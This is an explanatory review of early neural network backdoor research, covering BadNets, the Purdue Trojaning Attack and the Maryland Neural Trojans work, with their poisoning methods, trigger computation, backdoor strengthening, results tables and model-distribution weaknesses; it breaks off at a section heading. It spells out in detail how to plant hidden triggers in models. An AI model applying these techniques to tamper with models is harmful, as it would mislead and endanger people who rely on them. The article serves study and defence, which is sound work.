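# BadNets and the Trojaning Attack: the origins of neural network backdoor research

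## What is a neural network backdoor, and where did the idea come from?

A neural network backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a signal they chose, called the trigger. The trigger can be a few bright pixels in the corner of a picture, a sticker on a road sign or a short burst of noise in a recording. On inputs without the trigger, the model works about as well as one without a backdoor, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor.

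Much of the later research builds on two papers. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considered an attacker whom the victim hires to train a model. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) considered an attacker who downloads a finished model, alters it without seeing the training data, and republishes it.

### Classifiers, training and borrowed models

Most models in this early work are classifiers. A classifier is a function $F_\Theta$ that takes an input $x$, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns one number for each possible class. The numbers act as probabilities, and the model's answer is the class with the highest number. $\Theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and a large network has millions of them.

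Inside, the network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each layer takes the outputs of the layer before it, multiplies them by weights, adds constants called biases, and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function $\phi$:

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i), \qquad a_0 = x$$

The values $a_i$ are the layer's activations. A person chooses the architecture, meaning the number, size and type of the layers. The weights and biases come from training, which starts from a set of $S$ examples $x_i$ with known correct labels $z_i$ and looks for the parameters that make the total error, or loss $\mathcal{L}$, as small as possible:

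$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_\Theta \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i)$$

In practice, a computer adjusts the weights a little at a time, in whatever direction lowers the error. The examples and their labels are the only part of the formula that reflects the designer's intentions, so whoever controls them has a lot of influence over what the network ends up doing.

The user tests the trained model on validation data, a set of labelled examples not used in training, and calculates the share it gets right. This is a reliable test of how the model handles inputs like those in the validation set, but it gives no information about other kinds of input.

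In 2017 many users did not train their own models. A large image network could need weeks of computation on many graphics processors (GPUs), and Google, Microsoft and Amazon rented out machines or services for training. As one small sign of demand, Gu and colleagues note that the price of an Amazon machine with 16 GPUs hit its ceiling of $144 an hour two days before the 2017 submission deadline for NIPS, the largest machine learning conference.

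Transfer learning was the cheaper option. The early layers of an image model detect edges and simple shapes, which are useful for almost any image task. A user could download a trained model, keep those layers, and retrain the last few for a new task in a few hours on one GPU. Well-known networks such as AlexNet, VGG and Inception were free to download.

Either way, the user receives a file of weights from somebody else. An analyst who suspects a trojan in an ordinary program can read the code and work out at least part of what it does. Liu and colleagues point out that a network's weights can't be inspected this way, because they are matrices of numbers with no readable meaning.

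### Two conditions

A backdoored model has to meet two conditions, and Gu and colleagues wrote both down formally. Call the honestly trained parameters $\Theta^*$ and the attacker's parameters $\Theta^{adv}$. Let $a^*$ be the lowest validation accuracy that the user will accept. Let $\mathcal{P}(x)$ equal 1 if the input carries the trigger and 0 if it does not, and let $l(x)$ be the label that the attacker wants for it. Then:

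1. The model passes the user's test: $\mathcal{A}(F_{\Theta^{adv}}, D_{valid}) \geq a^*$, where $\mathcal{A}$ is accuracy on the validation data.
2. On every input with $\mathcal{P}(x) = 1$, the model answers $l(x)$, and an honest model would have answered something else.

Researchers measure the first condition by clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly. They measure the second by the attack success rate, the share of stamped inputs (ordinary inputs with the trigger added) that produce the attacker's chosen output. Both figures are needed because a model that gave the attacker's chosen output, such as "speed limit", for every picture would have a perfect attack success rate, but its clean accuracy would be too low for anyone to use it.

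The second condition is slightly too strict if taken literally. If the attacker wants every stamped sign read as a speed limit, a real speed-limit sign with the sticker on it violates the condition, because the honest model gives the same answer. The definition also covers more than stamps on images. $\mathcal{P}$ can be any property of the input, and the attacker may want one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack) or accept any wrong answer (an untargeted one). Yingqi Liu, first author of the Purdue paper, later used a narrower definition in a doctoral dissertation, *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, which treats "trojan attack" and "backdoor attack" as synonyms and specifies a single output label for stamped inputs.

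### One stop sign, three attacks

Suppose that a self-driving car reads a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. An attacker could have brought this about in several ways.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the model before the car uses it. NIST (2019), the US standards institute, describes the simplest method, which is to add a few images of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data, labelled as speed-limit signs. The trained model reads plain stop signs correctly, but anyone who knows about the yellow squares can make it mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign by putting a yellow sticky note on it.

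In an adversarial example attack, the attacker alters the input to a model that has not been tampered with. The attacker looks for a weakness that training left by accident and computes a pattern that exploits it. Evtimov and colleagues did this to road signs in the summer of 2017. Schneier (2017), in *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs*, quoted their result that the altered stop sign was classified as a speed-limit sign in 100% of the testing conditions. The pattern on the sticker in this kind of attack depends on the model's weakness, whereas a backdoor attacker can choose any sticker, including an inconspicuous one.

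In older forms of poisoning, the attacker also corrupts the training data, but does so to make the model worse at its normal task. The car would misread plain stop signs too, and a validation set that included some would reveal the errors.

In the expanded 2019 journal version of *BadNets*, Gu, Liu and colleagues fit these cases into an older division of attacks on machine learning. Exploratory attacks, such as adversarial examples, change the inputs to a finished model, while causative attacks, which include both backdoors and older poisoning attacks, corrupt its training. This division separates the stop-sign cases well enough, but two of the contrasts in this literature need care.

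The *BadNets* preprint cites work on universal adversarial perturbations, in which one fixed pattern causes a model that nobody has tampered with to misclassify many different images. Liu and colleagues say that their trigger works on any input, whereas earlier perturbation attacks had to craft a new change for each input, but this was not true of universal perturbations. A backdoor differs from these because someone deliberately built the response to the pattern into the model.

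The word "poisoning" can name a method or an outcome. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg planted their backdoors by poisoning the training set with falsely labeled examples. Their attack therefore differs from older poisoning attacks in what the attacker wants from the corrupted data and in whether the damage shows on ordinary inputs.

### Spam filters, intrusion detectors and a network that carried malware

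Attacks through training data are older than deep learning. Gu and colleagues trace them to statistical spam filters, where some attackers wrote messages that slipped past the filter and others fed it training data that made it block legitimate mail. Later attacks targeted intrusion detectors. Newsome and colleagues devised attacks on the training of Polygraph, a virus detection system, that made it both miss hostile traffic and raise false alarms. Chung and Mok attacked Autograph, which kept learning from live traffic, by getting it to learn signatures that matched harmless traffic. They called this an allergy attack.

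Attackers in this earlier work could usually influence only a fixed share of the training data, or some of the inputs to a system that kept updating itself. Gu and colleagues think this limit was reasonable at the time, because those models took little computation to train and people had little reason to outsource the training. Deep networks take much more computation, which gave people a reason to outsource, so Gu and colleagues let their attacker control the entire training procedure.

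Gu and colleagues name a study by Shen and colleagues as the closest to their own work. It covers collaborative deep learning, where many users contribute data to one shared model. An attacker who poisoned 10% of the data could make the model misclassify a target class 99% of the time. But Gu and colleagues expect validation to catch this attack, because the model then fails on ordinary members of that class.

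By then, Geigel (2013) had already applied the word "trojan" to neural networks. "Neural network trojan" described a network whose weights hold a malicious payload alongside what the network has learned for its proper task. One specific input causes the data to be interpreted as a payload. The attack requires both a compromised dataset and modified code. Geigel built two versions, one on a basic network and one with extra connections for processing sequences, and tested them with synthetic payloads and an existing binary one. Geigel's doctoral thesis, *Unsupervised Learning Trojan* (2014), extended the idea to algorithms that learn without labels, in a setting where the attacker does not control most of the environment.

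Liu and colleagues cite both works as predecessors in trojaning. They say these earlier attacks intercept the training phase to produce a network that can emit encoded commands, such as the Unix command that deletes every file it can reach. Geigel's design has the secret trigger and normal outward behaviour of the later attacks, but it does harm through hidden instructions that something on the computer running the network has to carry out. In the 2017 attacks, the wrong classification is itself the harm, and the victim's software can be entirely clean.

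### The Maryland paper

A third group came to nearly the same idea from hardware security in 2017. *Neural Trojans*, by Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) at the University of Maryland, describes a system designer who buys a trained network as a ready-made component, much as chip designers buy circuit blocks. The vendor might have trained it to do something extra. In their example, an access-control system recognises a spy's face as that of someone allowed to enter.

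Liu, Xie and Srivastava took the name from hardware trojans, malicious changes to a circuit that stay dormant except in rare conditions. They noted that the comparison is imperfect because a chip buyer may have a trusted "golden" chip to compare against, while a network buyer has no such reference. People also expect a neural network to make occasional mistakes, so one wrong answer doesn't prove that it contains a trojan. The researchers also drew on watermarking, in which the honest maker of a network trains it to give prearranged answers to certain inputs as proof of authorship. They asked what would happen if the extra function were malicious.

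Their trigger is a whole input of an unexpected kind, rather than a stamp added to an ordinary input. They trained a small network, with one hidden layer of 300 neurons, on 60,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and 864 images of the digit 4 in printed computer fonts. They made ten such networks, each with a different digit as the label for the printed 4s. On average, 99.2% of the printed 4s in the test set produced the attacker's label. Accuracy on handwritten digits averaged 97.77%, compared with 97.97% for a network without a trojan. One of the ten networks labels printed 4s correctly, so it is not really an attack, but including it hardly changes the average.

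Much of the paper is about defence:

- **Detecting odd inputs.** Decision trees trained on handwritten digits flagged 99.8% of the printed 4s, but also 12.2% of the legitimate digits.
- **Retraining.** Further training on 12,000 legitimate examples cut the trojan's success to 5.9% and cost about two points of accuracy. The buyer needs labelled data and access to the weights.
- **Preprocessing.** A second network, trained only to reproduce legitimate digits, redrew each input before the classifier saw it. This disabled 90.2% of the triggers, and accuracy fell by 2.36 points.

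These results come from one tiny network and a trigger that looks quite unlike the normal data. A handwritten digit with one altered pixel would be a harder case for the detector and the preprocessor.

### Who was first?

The *BadNets* preprint appeared on arXiv in August 2017, and *Neural Trojans* followed in October. In December, Chen and colleagues described an attack in which the attacker can only slip examples into the training data.

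The Purdue work is harder to date. The university's library lists the technical report version, number 17-002, under 2017 without a month. The report cites a preprint from April 2017, so this text is no older than that. Its record in CORE, a catalogue of open-access papers, was last updated on 20 November 2017, so the report was online by then.

| Date | Work | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Between April and 20 November 2017 | *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu and colleagues (Purdue) | Technical report 17-002 |
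| August 2017 | *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues | arXiv preprint, revised in March 2019 |
| October 2017 | *Neural Trojans*, Liu, Xie and Srivastava (Maryland) | Preprint |
| December 2017 | Chen and colleagues | Preprint |
| December 2017 | *BadNets*, four-page version | NIPS workshop without formal proceedings |
| 18–21 February 2018 | *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu and colleagues (Purdue) | Paper at NDSS, a network security conference |
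| 2019 | *BadNets*, expanded, Gu and colleagues | Article in the journal IEEE Access |

*BadNets* therefore came before the Maryland paper, but these dates don't show whether it came before the Purdue report. The groups seem to have worked independently. The Maryland paper cites neither of the other two. None of the NDSS paper's 62 references is to *BadNets* or *Neural Trojans*, although *BadNets* had been public for six months when the conference met. The references do include page numbers for papers from a conference held in autumn 2017, so the Purdue group was probably still editing its paper after *BadNets* appeared, but this doesn't prove that the group had seen *BadNets*.

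Several papers nonetheless claim to be first at something, and the claims hold only in narrow forms. Liu and colleagues list as a contribution that they "propose the neural network trojaning attack", but their paper cites Geigel's "Neural network trojan". They could fairly claim an attack on published models that needs no training data. *PoTrojan*, from February 2018, presents its way of inserting "neural-level" trojans into pre-trained models as a first in the literature. The Purdue report on altering pre-trained models had already been online for months, so PoTrojan's claim depends on its particular design.

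Gu and colleagues say in the 2019 article that they show "for the first time" that transfer learning is vulnerable to their attack. They also say that earlier work by "Liu et al." covered only fully outsourced training. They cite two papers under that name and use the word "trojaning", which suggests they mean the Purdue group. If one of the two is the NDSS paper, their description is wrong, because the attacker in that paper alters a model that someone else has already trained, and the paper includes a transfer-learning experiment. The claim to be first could then be justified only by the 2017 preprint.

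In this literature, "Liu et al." is ambiguous. It can mean Yingqi Liu's group at Purdue or Yuntao Liu's at Maryland, and Kang Liu is the second author of the expanded *BadNets*. *A Survey on Neural Trojans* (2020), from Maryland, credits "Liu et al." with finding in 2017 that a few malicious samples mixed into the training data can embed hidden functionality. This description matches the Maryland experiment with printed 4s but not the Purdue attack, which does not use the original training data.

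## How did BadNets plant backdoors through outsourced training?

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg planted their backdoors by adding stamped pictures with wrong labels to the training set and training the network as usual. They did this with handwritten digits and American road signs. They then tested whether the road-sign backdoor survived when a user retrained the network for Swedish signs.

### What the attacker can and can't change

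In the main scenario, the user chooses the architecture and sends it with the training data to an outside trainer, who returns the trained weights. The user does not fully trust the trainer, so they hold back a validation set and accept the weights only if the model's accuracy on that set reaches $a^*$. Gu and colleagues suggest that this threshold could come from the user's knowledge of the problem, a simpler model trained in-house, or a service agreement.

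The attacker, who trains the network, wants weights $\Theta^{adv}$ that pass this test but still give the false label $l(x)$ whenever $\mathcal{P}(x) = 1$. The attacker never sees the validation set but can train the network in any way, including by adding examples with any label, changing settings such as the learning rate, and writing the weights by hand. The attacker can't change the architecture, because the user specified it and would notice an extra layer.

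In the other scenario the user downloads a trained network from a public repository, checks it on public data for its original task, and retrains part of it on private data for a new task. The attacker now needs the network to do well on the original task and, after retraining, on the new one. On inputs with the trigger, the retrained network has to differ from the one the user would have got by starting from an honest model:

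$$F^{tl}_{\Theta^{adv,tl}}(x) \neq F^{tl}_{\Theta^*,tl}(x)$$

Here the backdoor only has to cause a wrong answer, not a specific one, but this is harder to achieve because the user does the last part of the training.

### Hiding a trigger detector in a digit classifier

An attacker who could change the network's architecture could easily build a backdoor. The attacker could add a small second network alongside the original to detect the trigger, and a final layer that outputs the original network's answer unless the detector fires. But the user would see the extra parts. Gu and colleagues therefore asked whether training could make the original network both perform its normal task and detect the trigger, through its weights alone.

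The researchers tested the attack on the MNIST digits, using a standard network with two convolutional layers (which slide small filters across the picture) and two fully connected layers (which combine the results). Without a backdoor, the network classified 99.5% of digits correctly. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and another was a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. The researchers had checked that this corner was always dark in ordinary images, so no clean digit could set off the backdoor by accident.

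The researchers picked a fraction $p$ of the training images at random, made a stamped copy of each, and gave the copies the attacker's labels. They added these copies to the training set and kept the originals with their correct labels. Since a stamped digit and its original differ only in the stamp, the network can fit both labels only by learning to respond to the stamp. In some runs the training error did not converge until the researchers changed the step size and the number of images per update. A hired trainer can change these settings, unlike an attacker who can only add examples to the data.

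In the single-target attacks, the attacker wanted the network to label stamped images of one digit as another digit. Gu and colleagues tested all 90 combinations of source and target digits with the single-pixel trigger. The error rate on clean images was between 0.45% and 0.67%, compared with 0.5% for the network trained without a backdoor. On stamped images, they counted any answer other than the attacker's target as an error. The highest error rate was 0.09%, for 1s that the attacker wanted labeled as 5s, which is about one of MNIST's 1,135 test images of the digit 1.

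The all-to-all attack raised the label of every stamped digit by one, so that the network classified a stamped 3 as a 4. This is harder, because the network still has to recognise the digit to give the label the attacker wants. Building the attack from separate parts would take two complete classifiers and a detector, but a single network with the ordinary architecture learned it, with an average error of 0.56% on stamped images. Its error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for the network trained without the backdoor, a difference of about two images in a test set of 10,000.

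Gu and colleagues also varied the share of stamped images in the training data, using 10%, 33% and 50%. More stamped images made the backdoor more reliable and slightly raised the error on clean images, but 10% was enough for the backdoor to work. For MNIST, that means at least 6,000 stamped images. An attacker who runs the training can easily add that many, and later attacks needed far fewer.

When the researchers plotted the first-layer filters, they found some that seemed only to recognise the trigger. Training had produced something like a separate trigger detector within the architecture the user had requested.

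### Stickers on road signs

The road-sign experiment used 8,612 photographs taken from cars, with a box drawn around each sign. The network was Faster-RCNN, a detector with three parts. The first extracts features from the picture, the second proposes regions that might contain a sign, and the third classifies each region as a stop sign, a speed-limit sign, a warning sign or no sign.

The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on a real sign. Gu and colleagues used each sign's bounding box to place and scale the sticker. They had no data on the angle of the signs, so they did not tilt the sticker to match. For each sticker, they trained one network to read stop signs with the sticker as speed limit signs, and another to give a randomly chosen wrong answer for any sign with the sticker.

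These are the results for the stop-sign attack, in per cent:

| Test | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop signs, correct | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Clean speed-limit signs, correct | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Clean warning signs, correct | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| All clean signs, correct | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Stamped stop signs read as speed limits | not reported | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

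Gu and colleagues describe the average clean accuracy of all three backdoored networks as comparable to that of the honestly trained one. But in the network backdoored with the bomb sticker, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. The averages in the table imply that these signs made up a little over a fifth of the test images, so the 12-point loss barely changed the overall average. A user who checked each class separately might well have rejected this network.

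The attack may not regularly cause this loss, however. In the notes to their published code, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg give results for a slightly different implementation and division of the images. In that version, the bomb network got 84.1% of clean speed-limit signs right and the honest network 83.3%. The honest network's score on this class differs by five points between the two versions, which suggests that scores on this class are noisy.

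The honest network, a control missing from the table above, read fewer than 1.5% of stamped stop signs as speed limits, according to the same notes. The backdoored networks did so for 90.9% to 92.1%, so the stickers alone can't explain the result.

For the random-answer attack, Gu and colleagues report figures only for the yellow square. The backdoored network classified 1.3% of stamped signs correctly, compared with 82.0% for the honest network. Guessing among three types of sign would give about a third, so the backdoored network must have used information about the sign to avoid the correct answer. Its accuracy on clean signs was 86.4%, which the researchers call marginally lower than the honest network's 90.0%. The honest network's score on clean stop signs is 87.8% in this comparison and 89.7% in the other, although the overall average is the same in both, so one of the two scores is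 probably a copying error.

BadNets also tested the attack on a real stop sign near the researchers' office. They stuck a yellow Post-it note on the sign and photographed it, and the network labelled it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that a backdoor trained on digitally pasted squares can respond to a paper one. But a single photograph doesn't show how often the attack would work from a moving car, at other angles or in poor light.

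### Neurons that respond to the sticker

Gu and colleagues found no obvious trigger detector in the first-layer filters of the road-sign networks. They think this is partly because the signs, and so the stickers, appear at many sizes and angles. In the last convolutional layer, they compared average activations on clean and stamped pictures and found three groups of neurons that were, on average, active only on the stamped pictures. They concluded that these neurons fire if and only if the trigger is present. Averages can't show that this holds for every picture, and the retraining experiment gives some reason to doubt it.

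### Does the backdoor survive retraining?

In the transfer-learning scenario, the attacker publishes the backdoored network for American traffic signs, and a user adapts it to Swedish signs. The user keeps the convolutional layers, increases the number of output classes from three to five, and retrains all three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish pictures. This was a common method at the time, and it leaves the neurons that respond to the sticker unchanged.

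The adapted network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, slightly more than the 72.7% for a network adapted from an American one without a backdoor. When the sticker was added to the signs, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, and the neurons that respond to the sticker still fired.

A likely explanation is that training leaves the new layers' connections to the sticker neurons near their random starting values. These neurons are close to zero on clean Swedish pictures, and training hardly changes a weight that multiplies a value near zero. When a sticker appears, the neurons send a strong signal through these connections, which disrupts the answer without favoring any particular sign. That would fit the general loss of accuracy, with most stamped signs still read correctly.

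In the abstract, Gu and colleagues report an average accuracy drop of 25%, but the plain attack caused a smaller drop, from 74.9% to 61.6%, which is 13.3 percentage points, or 18% in relative terms. Some of that drop was not due to the backdoor, since the sticker also lowered the honest network's accuracy, from 72.7% to 70.2%. On signs with the sticker, the backdoored network was 8.6 points less accurate than the honest one.

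The 25% comes from a further step that the researchers call backdoor strengthening. Before publishing the American network, the attacker multiplies the input weights and biases of the sticker neurons by a factor $k$, so that they fire $k$ times as strongly. The accuracy figures below are theirs, and the last two columns follow from them by subtraction:

| $k$ | Clean (%) | Stamped (%) | Fall within the same network (points) | Shortfall against the honest network's 70.2% on stamped signs (points) |
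|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9 | 61.6 | 13.3 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 71.3 | 49.7 | 21.6 | 20.5 |
| 20 | 68.3 | 45.1 | 23.2 | 25.1 |
| 30 | 65.3 | 40.5 | 24.8 | 29.7 |
| 50 | 62.4 | 34.3 | 28.1 | 35.9 |
| 70 | 60.8 | 32.8 | 28.0 | 37.4 |
| 100 | 59.4 | 30.8 | 28.6 | 39.4 |

Gu and colleagues single out $k = 20$, where they report that accuracy falls by more than 25% on stamped images in return for a 3% drop on clean ones. The 25% figure is right only as a comparison with the honest network's accuracy on stamped images. The 3% figure doesn't match either sensible comparison, because clean accuracy at $k = 20$ is 4.4 points below that of the honest network and 6.6 points below that of the backdoored network before strengthening. Adrian Colyer repeated both figures unchanged in an October 2017 blog post about the paper.

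An attacker might do better with $k = 10$, which lowers clean accuracy by only 1.4 points compared with the honest network but still lowers accuracy on stamped signs by 20.5 points. Above $k = 50$, the gap between clean and stamped accuracy stops growing, so further strengthening mostly makes the network worse on both kinds of sign.

At least some of the sticker neurons probably respond to ordinary signs too, because accuracy on clean pictures falls steadily from 74.9% to 59.4% as the attacker strengthens them. The layer's non-linear function turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones alone, so a neuron that outputs zero on a clean picture still outputs zero when the attacker multiplies its weights and bias by 100. Strengthening neurons that fired only for the sticker would therefore leave clean accuracy unchanged.

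Gu and colleagues give the strengthened networks' accuracy only on Swedish signs. The attacker also wants good accuracy on the original American signs, which a careful user would check before downloading, but this remains untested for the strengthened networks.

### Getting a bad model to a user

Colyer thought an attack through transfer learning was more likely than one through outsourced training, since the companies that rent out training are mostly firms like Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The transfer-learning attacker has to get a backdoored file onto the user's computer, and Gu and colleagues examined two popular sources of free models to see how hard this would be.

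The Caffe Model Zoo was a wiki page for users of Caffe, a deep learning framework, and listed 44 models by the time of the 2019 article. Each entry normally linked to a short description on GitHub, which gave a download address for the weights and a SHA1 hash, a short string computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. An attacker could replace the weights by breaking into the server that holds them, or by swapping the file in transit if the connection is unencrypted. A user can detect either substitution by computing the hash of the downloaded file and comparing it with the published one. But in 2017 the researchers had also pointed out that an attacker could edit the wiki to link to a backdoored model with a valid hash.

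BadNets found 27 model descriptions in 2019, 20 of which had no hash. The popular Network in Network model had a hash that did not match its file, and none of the 25 comments under it mentioned this. BadNets suggests that the model's author may have updated the file and forgotten to update the hash. Caffe had a download script that checked hashes properly, but it failed on 22 of the 27 models, so most people were probably downloading by hand.

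Keras, another framework, downloaded its standard models automatically and had a recorded hash for checking each one. In the 2019 article, Gu and colleagues reported that a bug stopped this check from working. When they replaced a model's hash with zeros, Keras still loaded the model. They told the developers, and a later version of the Keras code stops with an error if a downloaded file doesn't match the hash supplied.

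The audit found no backdoored model in either place. It showed that a substitution could easily have gone unnoticed.

Gu and colleagues recommended that users get models from trusted sources over secure channels, and that repositories adopt digital signatures, as software distributors already had. A signature ties a file to whoever holds the signing key, while a hash posted beside the file is little help if an attacker can change both. Adoption was slow. According to *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023), only 132 of 63,182 model repositories (0.21%) on Hugging Face, a large model-sharing site, had signed changes.

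Google (2025) and its partners later released the first stable version of a library made for signing models. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the developer gets a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model, and a public log records the signature. Anyone can then check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

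Many people run a quantized copy of a model, which someone else has compressed by storing the weights less precisely, rather than the file the developer signed. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of such copies. None recorded enough about how its copy was made for an outsider to repeat the process and check the result. The obstacle was mostly missing records. For four repositories that disclosed more than most, Liu and Tsai worked out the missing settings and reproduced seven of eight files exactly.

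Signatures protect against a swapped model file, but they don't help in the main *BadNets* scenario, where the dishonest trainer made the model and can validly sign it. For that case, Gu and colleagues called for research into detecting backdoors in the network itself. In 2017 they suggested looking for sections that validation never activates and inspecting what those sections do. The sticker neurons would be natural candidates, but if some of them also respond to ordinary signs, as the strengthening results suggest, a search for completely inactive sections would miss those.

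## How did the Trojaning Attack work without the training data?

Liu and colleagues replaced the missing training data with inputs they computed from the model. They computed the trigger from the model too, looking for a pattern of pixels that strongly activated one of its inner neurons. They then retrained the later layers so that activating this neuron produced the label they wanted.

### The attacker and the published model

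The attacker downloads a trained network and can read and change all its weights, but has none of its training or test data. Liu and colleagues assumed this because people who publish models often withhold the data for privacy or copyright reasons. The attacker changes the weights but not the architecture, then republishes the model. In their example, a company publishes a network for self-driving cars, and the attacker's version makes the car take a U-turn whenever there is a special sign by the road.

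### Why further training was not enough

The simplest approach is to stamp a trigger on some public pictures, label them all as the target and continue training the model on them. Liu and colleagues tried this on VGG-FACE, a network that recognises 2,622 people. They took the pictures from Labeled Faces in the Wild, which includes none of those people, and used incremental learning, which trains a model on new data while preserving what it already does.

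The resulting model gave the attacker's label for 99% of stamped pictures of people it had not been trained to recognize, but for only 36% of stamped pictures of people it had. Its accuracy on pictures without the trigger fell by 4.5 points to 73.5%. Faces the model was trained on are the harder test because the trigger has to override a confident correct answer. Incremental learning makes only small changes to the weights, and Liu and colleagues think these were too small to outweigh what the model had learned about those faces.

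Two other failed designs gave the attacker a small part of the training data. In one, the researchers trained models on larger and larger subsets, with and without the trigger, and tried to extrapolate the weights for the full set. The best version had 64% clean accuracy and a 68% attack success rate. For linear extrapolation, the paper's text and table swap the two figures, 39% and 80%, but the attack is poor either way. In the other design, the researchers stamped pictures with an arbitrary logo, looked for neurons that responded to it and strengthened those neurons' connections to the output. This gave 65% clean accuracy and 64% success. The logo activated many neurons slightly but none strongly.

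### Computing a trigger for one neuron

The design that worked reverses the order: the attacker picks a neuron first and then computes a trigger for it.

The attacker starts with a mask $M$, which is 1 for every pixel that the trigger may use and 0 elsewhere. The mask sets the trigger's shape, size and position, such as a square in a corner or the outline of the Apple logo. The attacker then chooses an inner layer and, within it, the neuron with the strongest connections to the layer before:

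$$n^* = \arg\max_t \sum_j |W_{j,t}|$$

Here $W_{j,t}$ is the weight from neuron $j$ in the earlier layer to neuron $t$. Liu and colleagues adopted this rule because some neurons had weak connections, and their activations hardly changed whatever pixels the researchers tried.

Next, the attacker looks for pixel values that push the neuron's activation $f_n(x)$ towards a high target value $v_n$. The cost to minimise, added up over the chosen neurons if there are several, is:

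$$C(x) = \sum_n (v_n - f_n(x))^2$$

The search starts with random values inside the mask and zeros outside it, and repeats one step:

$$x \leftarrow x - \eta\left(\frac{\partial C}{\partial x} \circ M\right)$$

The gradient $\partial C/\partial x$ measures how each pixel affects the cost, and $\eta$ is the step size. Multiplying element by element by the mask keeps every pixel outside the trigger at zero. The procedure resembles ordinary training, except that the pixels change and the weights stay fixed. It stops when the cost is low enough or after a set number of steps. In the paper's example, the chosen neuron has a value of 0.1 when the trigger is a plain logo. The attacker sets a target of 100, and the search reaches only 10, but that is high enough for the attack to work.

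An arbitrary logo slightly affects many neurons, so an attacker who used one as the trigger would have to enlarge many weights, which would change the model's answers to normal inputs. With a computed trigger, the attacker mainly has to strengthen the path from one neuron to the target label.

Liu and colleagues tested their rule for choosing a neuron by comparing its pick with a random neuron in the face model. The trigger for the chosen neuron raised that neuron's activation from 0 to 107.06, and 91.6% of known faces stamped with the trigger produced the target label. With the random neuron, the activation stayed at 0 and the success rate was 47.4%. Clean accuracy was also lower with the random neuron, at 57.3% compared with 71.7%. The test covered only two neurons, one of which did not respond to its trigger. The 91.6% may also be a copying error, because the main results give 86.8% for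 what seems to be the same model and 91.6% for another measure in the same column. Even 86.8% would still be a large advantage over the random neuron.

Liu and colleagues also tried computing the trigger directly for the output neuron of the target label. This trigger worked on only 18.7% of the known faces stamped with it, compared with 100% for one computed for an inner neuron. Clean accuracy was 78.0% in both cases. The output trigger did raise its neuron to 0.987 out of 1, so it probably failed because its effect was too weak when a face was in the same picture. They also point out that an attacker who targets the output layer has no later layers to retrain.

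In *TrojanZoo*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) reimplemented the Trojaning Attack and *BadNets* and compared them on small pictures in ten classes. With a trigger of 3 by 3 pixels at 80% transparency, the Trojaning Attack's computed pattern succeeded 91.5% of the time and the fixed *BadNets* pattern 72.4%. The rates were 100% and 94.5% with an opaque trigger, and 98.5% and 97.6% when the nine faint pixels were scattered across the picture. In *Prompting the Unseen* (2024), a paper on detecting backdoors, both attacks reached 100% on the same set of pictures. Computing the trigger therefore seems to help most when the trigger is hard to see. The *TrojanZoo* comparison does not test the other half of the method, the substitute training data, because its version retrains the model on real pictures, much as *BadNets* does.

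### Rebuilding a training set from the model

If the attacker retrained the model only on stamped pictures, it would lose some of its ability to recognise ordinary ones. To prevent this, the attacker needs examples of every class, and gets them by model inversion, which means searching for an input that the model assigns to a chosen class. For each label $k$, the attacker minimises:

$$(1 - F_k(x))^2$$

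where $F_k(x)$ is the model's confidence in that label. This time every pixel can change. For the face model, Liu and colleagues started from an average of many public photographs, which shortens the search, and raised the confidence from about 0.1 to about 1.0. (The published pseudocode has the stopping test the wrong way round at this point, so anyone following it literally would stop immediately.)

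The resulting image usually looks nothing like the person. It only has to make the model output that person's name, so that retraining on it helps the model keep associating the name with the features it already uses.

These computed pictures are full of sharp jumps between neighbouring pixels, and the retrained model might learn the jumps as if they were features of a face. After each step, the attacker therefore replaces the picture $x$ with a smoother one, $y$, by solving:

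$$\min_y \; \frac{1}{2}\sum_n (x_n - y_n)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(y_{i+1,j}-y_{i,j})^2 + (y_{i,j+1}-y_{i,j})^2}$$

The first term keeps $y$ close to $x$, the second penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Smoothing raised the trojaned model's clean accuracy from 69.7% to 71.4%, a gain of 1.7 percentage points, not the 2.7% stated in the paper's text.

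### Retraining the later layers

The attacker uses each substitute picture twice: once unchanged, with its own label, and once with the trigger added and the target label. The attacker then retrains the original model on both versions, changing only the layers after the chosen neuron. This strengthens the connection from that neuron to the target label, from 0.5 to 1 in the paper's illustration, and weakens other connections to the target so that the model does not start assigning that label to ordinary faces.

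Liu and colleagues got their best results from middle layers. In an early convolutional layer, each neuron takes input from only a small part of the picture, so much of the trigger has no effect on it. Choosing a late layer leaves the attacker few weights to retrain. Using every neuron in a layer instead of just one cut the attack's success on known faces from 86.8% to 53.4% and clean accuracy from 71.7% to 62.2%.

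### Any face becomes A.J. Buckley

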